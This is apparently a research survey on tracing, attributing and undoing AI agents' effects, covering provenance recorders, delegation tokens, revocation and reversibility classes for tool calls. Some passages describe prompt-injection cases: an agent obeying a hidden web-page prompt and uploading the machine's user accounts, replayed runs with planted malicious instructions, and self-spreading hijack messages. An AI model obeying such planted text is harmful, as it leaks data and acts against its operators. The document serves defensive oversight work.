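### Testing Agent-Warden

In that test, the agent ran a script that wrote a temporary file and then renamed it. An unrelated monitoring script read the renamed file using `cat`, a standard program that prints files. The `cat` process got a mark from the file and passed it to the monitoring script when it ended, so the monitoring script's log also counted as influenced by the agent.

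Cui and colleagues ran the same task with Langfuse, a platform for logging AI applications. Langfuse recorded the steps inside the agent's application, but nothing that happened after the script wrote the file. They add that Langfuse can follow work across several programs if developers build each one to pass along a shared identifier.

The researchers ran the test 30 times for each combination of two processor types and two versions of Agent-Warden, and inspected the graphs by hand. All 120 runs produced the expected chain. In the recorded workload, a separate service tried to read a marked file tens of seconds after the agent's main work had ended, and Agent-Warden still made the connection. The researchers designed this one scenario to exercise the four rules, so it shows that the software follows them but gives little evidence of how much of a real agent's work they would capture.

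The two versions store the marks in different places. One uses a table indexed by process number. This works on kernels that lack newer storage features, but the table needs careful upkeep because Linux reuses process numbers. The other attaches each mark to the kernel's own record of the process or file, so the kernel discards the mark when it discards the record.

To measure how much Agent-Warden slows a machine, Cui and colleagues repeated a cycle of starting processes and reading, writing and renaming files 1,000 times. On the faster processor, the slowdown was 0.2% for one version and 1.1% for the other, both less than the variation between rounds. On the slower processor, it was 3.5% for both. If real workloads behave similarly, the slowdown would be small enough for most operators to leave Agent-Warden on permanently.

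Agent-Warden covers processes and regular files, and assumes that nobody has tampered with the kernel. It does not follow network connections, so it would log the copying process but not the arrival of the records in the new database. Effects on outside services need other kinds of record. Agent-Warden also doesn't track file deletions, a serious omission for anyone who wants to undo an agent's work.

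The marks on files exist only in memory. If the server restarts at midnight, `copy.sh` and the job table survive on the disk without their marks, and the 2 a.m. job runs as if it had no connection to the agent. Cui and colleagues suggest storing the marks on disk alongside the files, though this would be somewhat slower.

### Linking events to the model's requests

Agent-Warden's graph would show that `copy.sh` wrote an export file, but not why the agent ran `copy.sh`. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, record both sides. One eBPF program reads the messages between the agent and the model on the agent's own machine, before encryption or after decryption. Another records what the agent's process and its descendants do. AgentSight then matches the two streams using three clues:

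- whether the process descends from the agent
- whether the event happened within a short window, of 100 to 500 milliseconds, after a response from the model
- whether a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

A second language model then reads the combined record and looks for anything suspicious.

In one test, Zheng and colleagues asked an agent to download and build a program. Following the program's instructions, the agent visited a web page with a hidden prompt. It obeyed the prompt and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded the whole chain from the page visit to the upload and condensed 521 events into 37. The second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task. An investigator with only the system calls would have seen the upload, but not the prompt that led to it.

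AgentSight slowed three coding tasks by between 0.4% and 4.9%, or 2.9% on average. The researchers ran each task only three times with AgentSight and three times without.

The matching is partly guesswork, since two events can happen close together by coincidence. It also works better for immediate effects than for delayed ones. The nightly job starts hours after the model's response and isn't a descendant of the agent's process, so AgentSight's filter would leave it out. The two systems would work well together, because AgentSight could show why the agent scheduled the job and Agent-Warden could connect the job's later runs to the agent.

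### A record that lists what is missing

Most logs give no sign that an entry is missing. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that checks for missing entries. The runtime is a layer of software that carries out operations for the agent. Before it sends an operation to the file system or an outside service, it saves a note of what it is about to do. Afterwards it classifies the outcome as committed, failed or unknown. If the machine crashes after sending a request but before the answer arrives, the runtime records the outcome as unknown rather than assuming that nothing happened and sending the request again.

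Each type of operation also has a list of the records it must leave, such as the authority for it, its outcome and an audit entry. A completeness check compares this list with the records that exist and lists any that are missing. If the record of a file write's outcome is missing, for example, an investigator can start by inspecting that file.

In 33 scripted tasks, every effect the runtime performed had a matching audit record. Three simpler setups, such as one that only asked for confirmation before each action, left no such records. Because the tasks were scripted, they tested the runtime rather than a model's choices.

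A record can pass this check and still leave out most of what happened. Zhang notes that the runtime can't observe the effects of code that runs outside it, which can include a script the agent has permission to run. The record for `copy.sh` could contain every required entry but nothing about the copying process.

### Gaps

Security researchers faced the same problem years earlier, when they tried to reconstruct what intruders had done. Some built tools to record whole-system provenance, the history of every process and file on a machine.

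*Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel*, by Bates, Tian and colleagues, counts a record of system activity as complete if it has no gaps. Linux has more than 170 points at which it checks whether a process may do something. Their system, Linux Provenance Modules, adds a recording step directly after each check, and the kernel refuses the operation if that step fails. As long as the kernel itself is sound, every operation that passes through these points is recorded. The overhead was as little as 2.7%, but a fault in the recorder can stop ordinary programs from working.

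Recorders like Agent-Warden and AgentSight let an operation go ahead whether or not its record is saved. The eBPF program puts each event in a buffer, a fixed area of memory, and a second program empties it. If events arrive faster than the second program can read them, some records are lost. AgentSight reduces this risk by discarding other programs' events before they reach the buffer. Older audit systems are known to lose events, but the tests of Agent-Warden and AgentSight measured speed and don't show how often events are lost.

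A single missing event can leave a cleanup incomplete. Suppose Agent-Warden misses `crontab` saving the nightly job. The job table and the scheduler then get no marks, and the job starts without one. The job gets a mark when it reads `copy.sh`, so the second export file still appears in the record, but the job table doesn't. An administrator who deletes both export files will find a new one the next morning, and the record won't show what keeps starting the job.

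Recorders also stop working when nobody maintains them. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) describes CamFlow, a replacement for earlier recorders such as Linux Provenance Modules. Two of CamFlow's developers had worked on those earlier systems, which nobody moved to newer versions of Linux because it would have taken many months. CamFlow is largely self-contained, and its developers updated it through several kernel versions in a few hours. Recording everything with CamFlow slowed the compilation of the Linux kernel by 2%, a simulated mail server by 11%, and one database operation by 22%.

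The records can eventually take up more space than the data they describe, so CamFlow lets users record selectively. Pasquier and colleagues warn that the record is then no longer guaranteed to be complete, and that the right selection depends on the question. Finding out where a file came from requires a record of every flow of information into it. Tracing an agent's effects means finding out where a file's contents went, so the record must include every flow out of the file.

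CamFlow can also attach many different labels to one file or process. That would help on a server with several agents, because each could have its own label. Agent-Warden uses the same mark for every agent, so an investigator has to go back through the graph to tell them apart.

### When almost everything counts as the agent's

The opposite error is to attribute too much to the agent. System calls show that a process read a marked file, but not whether it used what it read. The cautious choice is to treat everything the process writes afterwards as influenced by that file. Researchers call the result dependence explosion.

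The scheduler got a permanent mark when it read the agent's job table to run the nightly job. Every job it starts from then on gets a mark too, including other people's backups and reports.

The background copying process can do even more damage. The shell that started it has ended, so Linux has assigned it a new parent, such as systemd, the process that starts the server's services. When the copying finishes, the fourth rule passes the mark to systemd, and any service systemd starts later inherits it. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can pick the wrong parent in this way and leave the fix to future work.

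A shared log file has the same effect. Suppose the nightly job adds the line "312 records copied" to a log that 30 other programs read when they start, and each program then writes to its own file. Once all 30 have restarted, 61 items are marked because of that one line (the log, the 30 programs and their 30 files), even though possibly none of the programs used it. Any program that later reads one of those files will be marked too.

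Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar, in *Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics*, give the real example of the Linux shell's command history file. Each shell session reads this file and adds to it, so every session seems to depend on all earlier ones. For 1,000 sessions in a row, that makes $1000 \times 999 / 2 = 499{,}500$ dependencies, nearly all of them meaningless. A simple search forward from one event can reach millions of items, more than anyone can read. *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) describes graphs with over a million links and attributes their size to the volume of the logs and to simple rules, such as linking parent and child processes.

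False marks waste an analyst's time in an investigation, but they do more harm in a cleanup, where an operator who reverses everything marked will delete her colleagues' backups. A mark shows only that the agent could have influenced something. To apply the inaction baseline, the operator needs to know whether the backups would have been different without the agent, which a record of events doesn't show.

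### Reducing the explosion

The most direct remedy is to record in more detail. Software can follow individual bytes from a program's input to its output to link a particular output to a particular input. According to Hossain and colleagues, this makes programs run 2 to 10 times slower and requires extensive changes to them.

In *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, Lee, Zhang and Xu present a lower-overhead method called BEEP. Long-running programs tend to repeat a loop, with one round for each email, web page or request. All 94 programs in their study worked this way. BEEP finds the loops in the compiled program and logs where each round begins, along with any data that passes between rounds. An output can then be traced to the inputs of its own round and any connected rounds, rather than to everything the program has ever read.

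In one of their cases, a user visited 11 websites and received 14 emails in 29 minutes. A link in one email led to a malicious download. They compared four ways of tracing the download back to its source:

| Method | Links in the graph | Does the graph lead to the right email? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Linux audit log | 354 | Yes, among many false leads |
| Audit log plus which part of a file each program used | 354 | Yes, among many false leads |
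| Splitting activity at each network read | 145 | No |
| BEEP | 23 | Yes |

Over three cases, BEEP's graphs were about 41 times smaller than those from the standard log, and BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4%. In principle, splitting the scheduler's activity in this way could separate the agent's nightly job from everyone else's.

Logging which part of a file each program used removed no links in this case, because the programs read the files whole. Splitting activity at each network read was too crude, removing more than half of the links, including one the investigator needed. Timing did no better, because the browser connection closest in time to the download was to Google, and 21 harmless connections had been active between the visit to the malicious page and the file reaching the disk. This is a reason to be cautious about AgentSight's use of timing as a clue.

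BEEP finds the loops through training runs, which may miss some. *MPI* avoids this problem by annotating a program with its high-level tasks, and it produced cleaner graphs than BEEP with less overhead. Both methods require someone to modify each program.

Hossain and colleagues built a system, MORSE, that weakens the marks instead of changing the programs. Marks on harmless-looking programs weaken over time, and weaken further when the program writes to a file, while marks on suspicious programs keep their full strength. They tested MORSE on data from two exercises in which professional teams attacked computer systems. It reduced false alarms more than tenfold, shrank the graphs by a factor of 35, and missed no significant activity by the attackers.

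Those results are excellent, but they may not carry over to agents. The marks fade on the assumption that a program corrupted by malicious input will misbehave soon after reading it. A scheduler working normally can read a job table in the evening and start the job at 2 a.m., when its mark may already have faded.

The survey *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) concluded that trimming the graph can only mitigate the problem, and that a fundamental solution needs finer recording with low overhead. *Minos* (2026) uses language models to do the trimming. Its four cooperating agents assess events one by one while working back from a sign of an attack to its cause. Across 14 attack scenarios, it reconstructed the attacks more faithfully than earlier methods, and with smaller graphs. Listing everything an agent has affected requires searching forward instead,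 with no known end point.

An operator can keep a full record of events and use a trimmed graph to decide what to inspect first. If a file turns up that nobody can explain, the full record still contains any links that the trimming wrongly removed.

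## Tracing accounts, credentials, sub-agents and messages

A kernel recorder can follow the agent's script until the script contacts another organisation's computer. The recorder then logs which process opened the connection, to what address, and when. The contents are normally encrypted, and the kernel has no record of what happens at the other end. If the script asks the company's cloud provider to create a service account, only the provider has a record of the new account.

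The provider's log identifies the caller by the credential sent with the request. It doesn't contain the process number or the instruction the agent was following, so an investigator may have to match it to the kernel log by time alone. Suppose the kernel log shows a connection at 14:02:07, and the provider's log shows a service account being created at 14:02:08. If three administrators use the same credential as the agent, one of them could have created the account.

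An identifier that appears in both logs is much better evidence. Cloud services often return a reference number for each request, and the agent's tools can save it, but a script the agent wrote may discard it. Most proposals therefore attach the identifier to the credential, because almost every request that changes something has to include a credential.

### One shared credential or several

Suppose the agent and its sub-agent both work through `ops-admin`, an account that three administrators and a backup program also use. Alternatively, the company could give this run of the agent its own identity, `migration-17`, and the sub-agent another, `migration-17-check`. The table shows what an investigator could learn from the cloud provider's logs in each case, if the company has turned on logging for reads as well as changes.

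| Question | Shared credential | Separate credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Who created the service account? | `ops-admin`, so any of its users | `migration-17` |
| Who issued the access key? | `ops-admin`, so any of its users | `migration-17` |
| Who used the key afterwards? | The service account, so anyone with a copy of the key | The same |
| Who read the records in order to check them? | `ops-admin`, so any of its users | `migration-17-check` |
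| Where is the sub-agent's copy? | Unknown, unless it is in storage that logs writes; even then, any user of `ops-admin` could have saved it | Unknown, unless it is in storage that logs writes; the entry then identifies the sub-agent |

Separate identities make most of these questions easy to answer, but they don't show who or what used the key. The log contains the service account's name whether the key was used by the nightly job, an administrator or a thief. The caller's network address may be a clue, though Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, note that these addresses can change and that several users can share one.

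The sub-agent's copy is also hard to find if the sub-agent saved it to a local disk. The provider's log would show that the sub-agent read the records but not what it did with them next. The company would need a recorder on the sub-agent's machine to see that.

### Identities for single runs

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, where an instance is roughly one user's session with the system. One part of the ID identifies the system and another identifies the instance. The ID can also link to information such as past incidents, the instance that created this one, and any instances it has created.

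Chan, Kolt and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates several sub-agents, possibly at different AI companies, and each makes some of the calls. The telephone company stores the sub-agent's ID with the record of each call. When victims complain, investigators can follow the links from a single call to the original agent and its user. They acknowledge that the police might be able to find the user without the IDs, by asking internet providers to trace network addresses, in which case the IDs would only save time.

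Chan, Wei and colleagues point out that an ordinary access token for one service can't link an agent's activity across several services, or link a sub-agent's activity to the agent that created it.

The links are easy to break, however. A user can copy the text of one session into a new one, which then has no record of the earlier session. People who run their own models may not attach an ID. An attacker could also present somebody else's ID, so Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest digital signatures and advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

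How long an agent's identity should last is still unsettled. In a 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the US standards agency NIST asks whether an agent's identity information should be specific to a task or fixed. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a session description from the Identiverse conference. An investigator can't use a fixed identity to distinguish one run from another, but if each run gets its own identity, a company that starts the agent 100 times a day creates 36,500 identities a year.

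Those identities also leave accounts and credentials behind. If the company deletes `migration-17` when the run ends, the service account and its key remain, and the log attributes them to a creator that no longer exists. A credential with no current owner is called orphaned. Ding and colleagues warn that when an agent keeps its state between sessions, a credential it has saved can grant access long after the user meant that access to end.

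Resource tags make orphans easier to find. Many cloud services allow these labels, such as `run: migration-17` or `owner: Dana`, on the things they store. An administrator can then list everything with a given tag without searching the logs. But the list leaves out anything that wasn't tagged, and anyone with permission to edit a resource may be able to remove its tag. Having the operator's software add tags automatically is safer than relying on the model to add them, though a copied key file still won't have a tag.

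### Tokens that identify both the user and the agent

A trace should also show who asked for the work. OAuth, a widely used family of standards, lets a program use a service on someone's behalf without that person's password. The program presents a token instead. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how the program can trade this token for a new one that suits the next service.

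The new token can take two forms. With impersonation, it identifies only Dana, the employee who set the task, and the service can't distinguish the agent from her. With delegation, it identifies Dana and also the agent acting for her. If the agent passes work to a sub-agent, the entries can nest:

```
{
  "sub": "dana@company.example",
  "act": {
    "sub": "checking-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "migration-agent" }
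  }
}
```

Here Dana is the subject, the checking agent (the sub-agent in the example) is the current actor, and the migration agent is an earlier actor. A service that logs this token records the whole chain in a single entry. The standard includes earlier actors for information only, and the service must ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request.

In practice the chain is often incomplete. The standard lets the server that issues tokens decide whether to include both parties. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) observes that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking the chain over several exchanges, and proposes six sets of rules. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds a similar inconsistency between types of token. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture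 for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026), existing systems for deciding access typically keep only the most recent caller in the chain. In the example, the database's log would then show the checking agent but not Dana or the migration agent.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller version with three tokens. One identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a third delegates authority from the user to the agent. The user logs in to an identity provider, registers the agent there, and signs the delegation token, which refers to the other two. A service can then check all three before it lets the agent act. The delegation token should include conditions such as an expiry time or an address for checking whether the user has revoked it.

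It can also include a web address where services log what the agent did. This could be the most useful part for tracing, since only the remote service has a record of what it created. The logging works only if services choose to send their records.

Companies seem willing to build on existing standards. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from AWS, OpenAI, Okta and other firms, recommends applying OAuth and related standards to agents instead of inventing new protocols. A working group of the IETF, which develops internet standards, has adopted the draft.

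### The delegation tree

A delegation tree shows where each agent or credential got its authority. Suppose that the checking agent has passed some addresses to a supplier's service for verification. Each item below has authority because of the one above it:

```
Dana
└─ migration agent
   ├─ service account
   │  └─ access key
   │     └─ nightly job
   └─ checking agent
      └─ address service (run by a supplier)
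```

Revoking the migration agent's authority doesn't necessarily revoke the credentials issued under it, because each credential is usually separate once issued. Jones and colleagues describe a token exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the old token and the new one. A system may pass revocations on, but the standard doesn't require it.

Suppose an administrator cancels the task at 5 p.m., kills the agent's process and revokes its token. All three operations succeed, but at 2 a.m. the nightly job copies the records again with the access key.

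Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why it isn't enough to cancel a task, end its process or revoke its token. A confirmed cancellation means that a service accepted or attempted the request, but the work may still be running. MCP, which connects agents to tools, and A2A, which connects agents to other agents, both treat cancellation as something the other side tries to do. When one process ends, others may continue. Revoking a token doesn't affect other credentials that were issued using it, or operations that a service has already accepted. A queued request can therefore take effect after the administrator has received confirmation of all three operations.

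### What expiry achieves

Expiry ends a credential's use without anyone having to find it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) adds a rule that a delegation must end no later than the one it came from:

$$t_{\text{end}}(\text{child}) \leq t_{\text{end}}(\text{parent})$$

The child also can't have wider permissions than the parent. If the migration agent's authority ends at 6 p.m., so does the checking agent's, even if the company has forgotten that the checking agent exists. The same proposal recommends short-lived grants for high-risk operations, because a revocation may take time to reach a disconnected task.

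A stricter method ties each credential to a heartbeat, a regular proof that the parent is still running. If the parent stops, its descendants lose their authority after a limited delay, which *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) calls the "zombie window". This would suit the checking agent but not the nightly job, which is supposed to keep running after the agent has finished and so, like any work meant to outlast its creator, needs authority from another source.

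Relying on expiry misses credentials that outlast the ones used to create them. The migration agent may use a one-hour token to issue an access key that, by default, never expires. OAuth also has refresh tokens, which a program uses to obtain new tokens. Jones and colleagues allow a server to issue one during an exchange so that a program can keep working after the original credential is no longer valid.

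Like deleting a key, expiry doesn't retrieve anything that somebody has already copied with it.

### Cascading revocation

An administrator who can't wait for an agent's authority to expire could revoke it, along with all authority delegated from it. This cascading revocation works well if the delegations form a tree, but they often don't, because one agent can work for several others.

Suppose a billing agent has also authorised the checking agent, for a different task. When the company withdraws the migration agent's delegation, the checking agent should keep working for the billing agent. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define the set of agents that should lose their authority when the company withdraws a delegation $e$ as

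$$T(e, G) = \text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

$G$ is the whole network of delegations, and $\text{reach}(G)$ is the set of agents with a chain of valid delegations from a trusted starting point. The formula selects the agents that had such a chain before the withdrawal and have none afterwards. The table applies it to the migration agent's delegation to the checking agent.

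| Who authorised the checking agent | Who should lose authority | Full cascade | Cascade within the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Migration agent only | Checking agent and address service | Stops both, correctly | Misses the address service |
| Migration agent and billing agent | Neither | Stops both, wrongly | Stops the checking agent, wrongly |

If the company withdraws both delegations together, its software has to remove both before it looks for surviving chains of delegation. If the software evaluates them one at a time, the other delegation will still support the checking agent each time, so the software won't stop any agent.

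Liu and colleagues replayed 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in a popular framework for building agents. In 13 of the 25, at least one agent had several parents, and in 8, agents were shared across organisations. In 320 cases, a full cascade would have stopped a shared agent that still had valid authority, and their method kept the agent running in all of them. In artificial networks of 100 to 2,000 agents, a full cascade wrongly stopped between 6 and 80 agents on average, depending on the network. These tests show that the problem is easy to produce, but they don't measure how common it is in companies.

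The method assumes that one valid delegation is enough, so it doesn't suit an agent that needs approval from two managers. It also calculates who should lose authority but doesn't deliver the revocation to them.

Zhu and Wang try to deal with work that is already under way. Their procedure has four main steps:

1. A central record marks the old authority as finished, so nobody can issue new credentials under it.
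2. Each service starts to reject operations that depend on it.
3. Each service accounts for what it accepted before that point.
4. A coordinator matches the handovers that each service sent with those that others received, so that nothing in transit goes uncounted.

An agent that also has authority from elsewhere can continue, but only after an explicit switch to the other source.

In tests with simulated services, an operation the agent had already scheduled went ahead in two runs where the administrator only cancelled the task, and in one where only the central record changed. It failed in two runs where the service also rejected the old authority. That rejection therefore seems essential, and it requires every service involved to cooperate. If the supplier's address service can't confirm what it has stopped, the procedure reports the result as indeterminate. Zhu and Wang argue that no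 observer could do better, because a service with one operation still waiting can look exactly like a service with none.

Parecki's *Global Token Revocation* (2026) is a simpler proposal that would let a security tool send a token server one request to revoke all of a user's tokens. This would help in an emergency, but it would also interrupt Dana's own work. It probably wouldn't affect the access key, which belongs to the service account rather than to her.

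### Rollback as a shared service

When an agent changes something on another organisation's system, the operator often needs that organisation's help to reverse it. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest shared infrastructure with a mechanism for reversing an agent's actions and a standard way to request a reversal. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and social media companies already take down posts. Similarly, whoever runs a messaging channel between agents could withdraw a message that hijacks each agent that reads it and makes that agent pass it on.

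They think rollback could be useful even if few organisations adopt it, whereas an agent's ID is useful only if other parties recognise it. But rollback can depend on identification, because a shop that wants to cancel an agent's orders has to know which ones the agent placed. If the agent used Dana's login, cancelling every order from her account would also cancel the ones she placed herself.

Organisations also have reasons to refuse rollbacks. Online shops would find it harder to predict demand if customers could freely reverse their agents' orders. Easy reversal might also make developers and users less careful, since somebody else would bear the consequences of their mistakes. Chan, Wei and colleagues suggest treating rollback like insurance, with a premium or a charge for each claim. They also accept that some effects, such as an injury caused by a robot, cannot be undone.

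### Messages

The company can trace the 40 emails quite well up to delivery. Its mail server can log each message's identifier, its recipient, and when the recipient's mail server accepted it, but not whether the customer read it. A reply usually includes the original message's identifier, so software can connect the two. If the customer forwards the email to her husband or phones the company about it, the company's mail log won't record it.

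Similarly, the telephone company's records of the scam calls show which sub-agent called which number, but not whether the person who answered then transferred money. Investigators find that out only when victims come forward. Chan, Wei and colleagues therefore propose systems through which people and other agents can report incidents. They note that a company would not see the effect of harmful text that its agent passes to someone else's agent.

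An agent's messages can also influence people and other agents outside the delegation tree. If a customer reads the email and changes her address at her bank, she acts on her own authority. If her AI agent reads the email and makes the change for her, it also acts on her authority. Revoking every credential the company has issued would not affect either of them.

One easy improvement is to put a reference number in each email the agent sends and have clerks enter it whenever a customer mentions the message. This would link the record a clerk corrected by hand to the agent's email, but only for customers who get in touch.

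## Judging before an action whether it can be undone

Tracing helps only after an agent has acted. Operators could avoid some cleanups by checking each action beforehand and holding back any that can't be reversed. To do this, they need a definition of "reversible" and reliable information about what each tool does.

### The definition from planning

Automated planning is the study of programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. A planner works from a model, which lists the facts that can be true or false and, for each action, the facts it requires and the facts it changes. Write $a[s]$ for the state that results from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The action is reversible in $s$ if some sequence $\pi$ of available actions leads back:

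$$\pi[a[s]] = s$$

*Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) defines an action as uniformly reversible if the same sequence of actions undoes it in every state where the action is possible. For example, if a robot moves from one room to another, moving back always reverses the move.

The right sequence of undo actions often depends on the state. Daum, Torralba and colleagues (2016) address this harder case in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning*. One of their examples is switching off an instrument on a satellite. Switching it on again wipes its calibration, so the satellite also has to turn to a calibration target and then back to wherever it was pointing. Their software took over four minutes to find an undo plan, which has 20 actions and six observations.

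An agent that overwrites a value without checking it first may not be able to restore it. Suppose an agent changes a setting to "fast" when it could have been either "slow" or "normal". The setting is now "fast" either way, so no fixed sequence of actions can restore the old value in both cases. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) uses this as a quick test: if an action changes a value that its requirements don't specify, no single undo procedure is guaranteed to work in every case. A saved copy solves the problem because it records which state to return to.

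Daum and colleagues also consider a weaker standard, which requires returning to a state at least as good as the old one. Every fact that was true before must be true again, but extra facts may remain. This suits a planner, since in their models an extra true fact never hinders a plan. It would suit a company less well, because the extra facts could include a leftover access key.

### Checking cloud operations

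Cloud administrators had a use for these ideas before agents did. Weber, Wada and colleagues (2012) point out in *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning* that changes are not always easy to revert. For example, a disk that is easy to attach to a running server may not be easy to detach, and changing the rules for automatic scaling also changes how many servers are running.

*Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2013) describes a checker that takes a model of each operation's effects and uses a planner to look for a way to undo it. If every operation passes, an administrator can undo any sequence of them. If one fails, the checker reports why, and the system can warn an administrator who is about to run that operation. When somebody wants to undo a change, the planner also produces the steps.

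According to Daum and colleagues, the checker analyzed 35 operations in Amazon's cloud in three seconds. It correctly classified all of them as reversible except creating an autoscaling group, but only after somebody had added facts missing from the model, such as that a stopped server has no network address attached. Without that fact, the checker included impossible situations in its analysis and wrongly classified starting a server as irreversible.

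Weber and colleagues describe a positive result as a formal guarantee. Daum and colleagues disagree, because the checker skips some states to save time and could miss one where the undo fails. Their own method covers all the states and took about 15 seconds.

Either result is only as accurate as the model. If a model records whether a disk exists but not what is on it, creating an empty disk counts as reversing a deletion. It is also hard for cloud customers to write a complete model because they have "limited visibility and indirect control", according to *Rollback Mechanisms for Cloud Management APIs Using AI Planning*.

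### Reversals that are expensive or uncertain

A yes-or-no answer to whether an action can be undone doesn't distinguish between removing an item from a shopping cart and returning a delivered parcel. Canonaco and colleagues assign each action a cost and ask whether the agent can get back to the earlier state within a budget. They also allow actions to have several possible outcomes.

In their example, a shopping agent adds an item to a cart. If this works, removing the item costs 1 unit. If the product has just sold out, searching for another also costs 1, so the agent can always get back to where it was for 1 unit. After placing an order that has not shipped, the agent can cancel it, search again and put the item back in the cart, for a total of 3. If the order has shipped, returning it costs 10, which brings the total to 12. But the product may sell out each time the agent tries to add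 it, so the cost has no upper limit, even though the agent will eventually succeed. Canonaco and colleagues suggest asking a human before any action if the cost of undoing it has no acceptable upper limit.

They tested their method on 1,871 actions in 20 benchmark worlds:

| Result | Actions |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed reversal within a fixed cost | 383 |
| Guaranteed reversal eventually, but no cost limit found | 506 |
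| Possible reversal, but no guarantee found | 11 |
| Irreversible | 158 |
| Unclassified | 813 |

These are small artificial worlds with complete and exact rules, and the method still left 43% of the actions unclassified. Nobody has such rules for a company's email, files and cloud account.

### Five classes of tool call

Waghmare and Sufi avoid the search by declaring in advance how recoverable each tool's effects are, using five classes. The examples in the table show how the classes apply to the agent that moved the customer records.

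| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Act | Reading a list of tables |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the recorded prior state | Act, then notify | Editing a private settings file after saving a copy |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable state | Ask, or use an approved budget | Renting a server that the company can cancel for a fixed fee |
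| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or unlimited effort; includes all changes to access and credentials | Ask every time | Issuing the access key |
| R4, irreversible | Impossible | Never act without authorization | Emailing the 40 customers |

R1 requires all three conditions for exact restoration given earlier (a full record, authority and no outside observers), so the same call can belong to different classes at different companies. A call with several effects takes the class of the least recoverable one. A tool that nobody has classified counts as R4.

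The class can also depend on the call's inputs. Previewing a file edit changes nothing, so a rule can move it to R0. Such rules have to be narrow. A database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. A company can also lower a file edit to R1 by saving a copy of the file, provided its software checks that the copy exists before making the edit.

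One of Waghmare and Sufi's conventions is questionable. They classify a call only by the change it makes, even if that change triggers a notification. Closing a support ticket might therefore count as restorable because the agent can reopen it, even if the system automatically emails the customer. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that this boundary needs clearer guidance.

They applied the classes to 536 tools from 20 servers that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Of these tools, 333 have no effect. Of the other 203, 115 are irreversible and only 31 are restorable. They made these draft judgments with AI assistance and without running most of the tools.

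### Disagreements about the labels

MCP already has a simpler system. A tool's developer can attach hints, called annotations, such as whether the tool only reads data, can destroy data, or reaches the outside world. Under the protocol, these hints are untrusted unless they come from a trusted source, because a malicious developer could label a destructive tool as read-only.

Waghmare and Sufi mapped the hints to their classes. A read-only tool becomes R0. Any other tool that reaches the outside world becomes R4. The rest become R3 if they are destructive and R1 if they are not. No combination of hints gives R2, because none of the hints covers compensation.

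Of the 481 tools that could be compared, the hints differed from the registry on 118. The hints were stricter for 85 and more lenient for 33. Many of these differences would not matter in practice, because both labels lead to a request for approval. But an operator who relied on the hints would ask for approval for 41 tools where the registry doesn't require it, and would let the agent proceed without approval for 20 where the registry does. Ten of those 20 are marked read-only in the hints and irreversible in the registry.

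Sufi then reviewed 150 of the registry's labels with AI assistance and gave ratings for 148. He agreed with the registry on 75, chose a stricter class for 67 and a more lenient one for six. The worst disagreement was over R1, the class that lets an agent change things without asking first. The registry puts 31 tools in this class, and Sufi agreed about one. Much of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

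The sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only a tenth of the R0 tools, which are easier to classify, so its agreement rate of about 50% is probably lower than the rate for the whole registry. If the agreement within each class held for the whole registry, the overall rate would be roughly 74%. Neither figure measures the registry's accuracy, because Sufi's ratings can't be assumed correct. He co-wrote the paper, and for 139 of the tools he approved batches of ratings that an AI system had proposed. At least one proposed rating was wrong, because the AI missed an option that saves a browser search tool's output to a file and rated the tool as having no effect.

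The comparison with the hints has the same limitation, because it compares developers' judgments with draft ones. To measure accuracy, someone would have to run each tool, try to undo its effects, and compare the states before and after. Waghmare and Sufi did this for a few tools and found that the R1 label for saving changes in Git, a version-control program, needs an exception.

### Replaying recorded runs

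To see how the classes would work as a safeguard, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, on two benchmarks. In 949 of the runs, malicious instructions had been planted for the agent to find. According to the benchmarks' records, the attack achieved its goal in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of those.

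They added a session guard to the classes. Once an agent has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. This includes web page visits, because a web address can contain the data.

| Rule for requesting approval | Attack actions caught | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity actions only | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
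| Every action that writes something | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| Five classes with the session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |
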